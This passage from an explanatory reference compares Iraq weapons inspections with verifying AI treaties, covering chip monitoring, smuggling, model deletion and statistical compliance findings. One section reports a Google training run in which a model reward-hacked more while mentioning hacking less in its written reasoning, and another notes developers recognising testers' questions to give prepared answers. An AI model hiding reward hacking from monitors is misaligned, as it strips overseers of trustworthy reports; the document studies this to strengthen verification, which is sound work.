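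Finding out what the chips computed is harder. The chips could log their own work, which would give inspectors the fullest view, but the inspectors would have to trust the chips' design and suppliers. Alternatively, a device could record the data moving through a cluster's network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" for this, but does not cover how to prevent the use of undeclared chips.

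Inspectors could also combine power meters with spot checks. They would rerun parts of a declared training run to check the claimed result, then compare the computation the run needed with the amount the chips had done, as estimated from the meter readings. This is much like UNSCOM's material balance, and in both cases a small percentage error in a large total can hide a violation. If a country has 100,000 chips and inspectors can estimate their total work to within 5 per cent, the margin equals the work of 5,000 chips, which is enough for a secret run on the scale that Baker and colleagues want to detect.

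The remaining methods depend on people. Employees could report violations through a protected channel, inspectors could interview staff, and intelligence agencies could use spies, intercepted communications and hacking. Governments could start on these fairly soon, but a whistleblower programme works only if enough people know about the violation and one of them is willing to talk.

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification: chip logs, network devices, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each could eventually verify compliance by itself, but until researchers make substantial progress, they expect that parties could get around the technical ones. They also warn that a system is only as good as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the easiest route. If inspectors caught 95 per cent of violations in declared data centres but only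 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a careful cheat would use a hidden one and face a 20 per cent risk of being caught.

### What Baker took from Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq accepted IAEA inspections of its declared nuclear facilities but used secret ones to come close to building a bomb, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The inspection system was never meant to find secret sites. Experts cited by Baker suggest that the system's negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find and report them.

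Governments responded by negotiating Additional Protocols, agreements that let the IAEA investigate suspect places well beyond a country's declared facilities. Baker found no known major failure of inspections under these wider powers, but said the powers were nearly untested against secret weapons work. He concluded that, with preparation, verifying AI treaties could become as manageable as verifying nuclear ones. Governments would need ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and a limited early system that they could expand quickly.

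Baker's review of the inspectors' record concentrates on violations they missed. A count of missed violations leaves out the opposite mistake, which governments made in 2003 when they were sure Iraq had weapons it did not have. A verification system for AI has to avoid both kinds of mistake.

The four inferences below are this reference's own; neither Baker nor the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) drew them. They come mainly from the later failure. One country's history is weak evidence for general rules, so the strength of each inference depends on the reasoning given for it.

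### Smuggled chips and banned training runs

Evidence that chips have got past export controls does not show that anyone has carried out a banned training run. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them. The United States restricts exports of such chips to China. Huang had not acknowledged smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) quotes him as calling the supply chain "very complicated", since Nvidia sells chips to other companies that assemble the computers.

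Smuggling the chips breaks American law, but it is weak evidence of what the buyers do with them. A company that can't get chips legally has a reason to smuggle them whether it plans to build a dangerous model or an ordinary shopping assistant. American agencies similarly read too much into Iraq's illegal attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which it was barred from importing even for rockets.

Smuggling is stronger evidence that a party is breaking an agreement when it could have bought the same goods legally. If an agreement let China buy chips for declared data centres, continued smuggling would be hard to explain except as a way of keeping chips off the register. Governments that want smuggling to be a useful warning sign should leave a legal way to buy chips. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for commercial reasons. They think checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace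 bans on whole countries and let American firms earn more.

A chip is much closer to a banned training run than an aluminium tube is to a bomb. Iraq would have needed thousands of centrifuges and a supply of uranium gas, while someone with several thousand smuggled chips mostly needs a building, electricity and engineers. A leak of chips should therefore reduce confidence in the register at once, because more could be running unseen, but accusing someone of a banned training run should require further evidence, such as signs that many of the chips are in one place and have been drawing power for months.

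Some violations would not involve smuggling chips. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports American lawmakers' concern that Chinese companies could use restricted computing power remotely. Chips used this way could be in an approved data centre and pass every location check.

### Deleting a model without witnesses

If a party destroys banned material without witnesses, it may never be able to prove that it did, even if it later becomes honest. Iraq was in this position for twelve years after it secretly destroyed weapons in 1991. An AI developer could end up in the same position if it trained a model above an agreed limit, became alarmed and deleted it.

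The developer would find it harder than Iraq did to prove destruction. Inspectors could dig up bomb fragments in Iraq, but a deleted model leaves no similar remains, and an empty disk doesn't rule out a copy elsewhere. Confessing would prove the violation but not the deletion, so the developer would be tempted to keep quiet. An agreement could reduce that temptation by allowing late declarations without penalty for a limited time and having inspectors watch the deletion.

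Digital records could close part of this gap. During training, a developer could regularly give inspectors a cryptographic hash of the model, a short code calculated from the model file that would change if the file were altered. In a later dispute, inspectors could rerun part of the training from the saved data and code and check whether the hashes matched, provided the calculation was exactly repeatable. This would help establish what the developer had trained, which Iraq could never do for many of its weapons, but it would not show that no copy of the model survived.

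Companies also delete data for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or protecting customers' privacy, so missing records can't always be treated as evidence of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as nuclear inspectors may, or define it as a breach of procedure. Iraq's experience favours the second approach for lost records. Inspectors could then penalise the loss without claiming that a hidden model exists. The penalty would have to be heavy enough that a developer with a banned model would not choose to accept it, and heavier if records kept disappearing.

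### Tests that the other side knows

Finding no violations is weaker evidence of compliance if the party being tested knows what the test measures. In an intercepted conversation that Colin Powell cited in February 2003, one Iraqi commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they came up. Anyone searching Iraqi messages for that phrase would have found fewer examples whether or not Iraq had the weapons.

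Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in an AI model. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, or taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. Google examined a small training run, not part of any product, that had penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

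The written reasoning could have been very misleading, as a rough calculation, again this reference's own, shows. Suppose the model produced 100 hacks at the start and the number grew by the same 26 per cent. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have reported a great improvement. Someone who read the reasoning carefully could still have found nearly two-thirds of the hacks, so the check would have been less effective but still useful.

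The comparison with Iraq is limited, because a model in a training run is not a government with a plan. But a measure can stop working even if no one intends to deceive. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that inspectors should keep some checks separate from anything a developer trains its models to pass.

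Inspectors can't keep everything secret, though, since few governments would accept a finding based on methods they had not seen. Tests can also work very well when the inspected party knows about them. The IAEA's safeguards agreements are public, yet Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the agency's standard safeguards. Knowing that a container of plutonium will be weighed doesn't change its weight. Knowing about a test undermines it most when a party can change the measurement without changing its behaviour, which is easy with written words and harder with electricity use.

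Inspectors can also publish their methods but choose sites and samples at random, as the IAEA does. This approach helps less with public AI products. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers' questions or internet addresses and give them specially prepared answers. Tests of public products would also miss any model that the developer used only internally.

### Sources that outlast the inspectors

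Intelligence agencies need sources that will still work if inspectors have to leave, as American agencies learned in Iraq after 1998. Chip logs, network devices and data-centre visits all need the consent of the government being monitored, and it could withdraw that consent in a day. Satellite pictures, chipmakers' sales records and human sources would remain.

Agencies should develop these sources while inspections are working, and use the inspections to test them. For example, an analyst could use satellite pictures to estimate how many chips a data centre holds, then compare the estimate with the inspectors' count. After doing this at 50 sites, the agency would know roughly how far to trust such estimates when inspectors could not go inside. American agencies had no such check in 2002, when they mistook extra satellite coverage for extra activity at Iraqi depots.

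Baker thinks the IAEA could not replace the tips it gets from national intelligence services about secret sites. But he also thinks an IAEA accusation based entirely on such tips would not be credible, so inspectors must have the authority to inspect those sites.

Curveball is the obvious counterexample, because his reports were still available after the inspectors left, but American intelligence would have been better off without them. An independent source is useful only if somebody can test its claims, and some of Curveball's could have been checked against satellite pictures of a wall. Spying can also make inspections harder to negotiate. Baker notes that the Soviet Union rejected inspections under the first strategic arms agreements because it feared espionage. Inspectors may therefore need to accept tips from intelligence agencies without passing information back.

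### Where AI differs from Iraq

The most important technical difference is that software is easy to copy. Iraq needed factories to make more missiles, but someone with access to a finished model can copy it and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Baker and colleagues accept that most of their methods might not detect small-scale use. Inspectors therefore have their best chance of detecting a violation before and during training. After that, a claim that no hidden copies exist would rarely deserve much confidence.

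AI capability can also change within months. The IAEA usually inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Inspectors of AI would need to check training runs about as often, and changes to finished models more often. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation, so a limit on computation that made sense when governments signed an agreement could soon be too high. Baker suggests lowering the limit over time.

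After Iraq lost a war, the Security Council could require it to prove its innocence. Nobody could impose such a demand on the United States or China, because each can veto the Council's resolutions. Under an AI agreement, each would probably both inspect and be inspected, which would give it some reason not to demand proof that it couldn't provide itself. Inspections also ran both ways in the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which set annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections. In the three treaties with the most extensive checks, Baker counts only one allegation of a secret, serious violation.

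Private companies also hold much of the evidence about AI. Nvidia may not know where a computer with its chips goes after another company has built and sold it, and it has a commercial reason not to investigate closely. Google published an awkward result about its training methods, but a less open company could have withheld it. Inspectors would therefore need access to company records even when companies did not want to give it. In some countries they would have better witnesses than the UN had in Iraq, because engineers there can resign, join a competitor and talk with much less to fear than Iraqi scientists had.

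### What a compliance finding should state

Inspectors who report on compliance should state what they looked for, how likely they were to miss it and what would change their judgement. The IAEA already does some of this. It aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material from declared facilities. In countries where it has only its basic powers, it does not report that there are no secret facilities. Even where states had also accepted wider inspections, it reported for 2021 that its evaluation of this question "remained ongoing" for 60 of the 132.

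For declared AI work, inspectors could calculate part of the risk. Suppose they rerun a random sample of a developer's training records and always recognise a false one:

chance of missing the falsification = (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Here *f* is the share of records that are false and *n* is the number the inspectors check. If 2 per cent are false and they check 150, they have about a 5 per cent chance of missing every false record. If only 0.2 per cent are false, the chance is about 74 per cent. Anyone who claims that inspectors would catch cheating 95 per cent of the time therefore has to say what share of the records they assume is false.

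Such a precise calculation isn't possible for hidden data centres, because nobody has a list of places to sample. Governments could get a rough figure from exercises in which one team hides chips and another tries to find them. Baker and colleagues recommend similar trials, known as red teaming, to find weaknesses in verification methods. Such exercises would probably overstate the chance of detection, since a real cheat might have more money and time than the hiding team.

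Here is an invented example of a finding. Inspectors looked for training runs above the limit at 40 declared data centres between January and June. They had a 95 per cent chance of detecting false records if at least 2 per cent were false, and they found no false records. They did not search for undeclared data centres, and estimate a 30 to 70 per cent chance that intelligence agencies would miss one. Records from one site are missing for March, which breaches the agreement's procedures but is not in itself evidence of a banned run. The inspectors would be more suspicious if a large amount of electricity use were unexplained, and would be reassured if the March records were recovered.

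Before they start, inspectors checking an AI agreement should estimate how likely they are to miss a violation and decide what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise they could explain away each empty search, as American agencies did with Iraq.

A government under pressure may still drop the qualifications, as the American agencies did in their public paper on Iraq's weapons. The inspectors could help by publishing the main finding themselves and stating its uncertainty in the same sentence.

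If inspectors state their chance of missing a violation, they could also show a cheat where to hide one. They could publish broad ranges and keep the details of particular sites confidential, but the parties to an agreement would probably insist on seeing more. This risk is real, but a government able to hide thousands of chips would probably study the system's weaknesses anyway.
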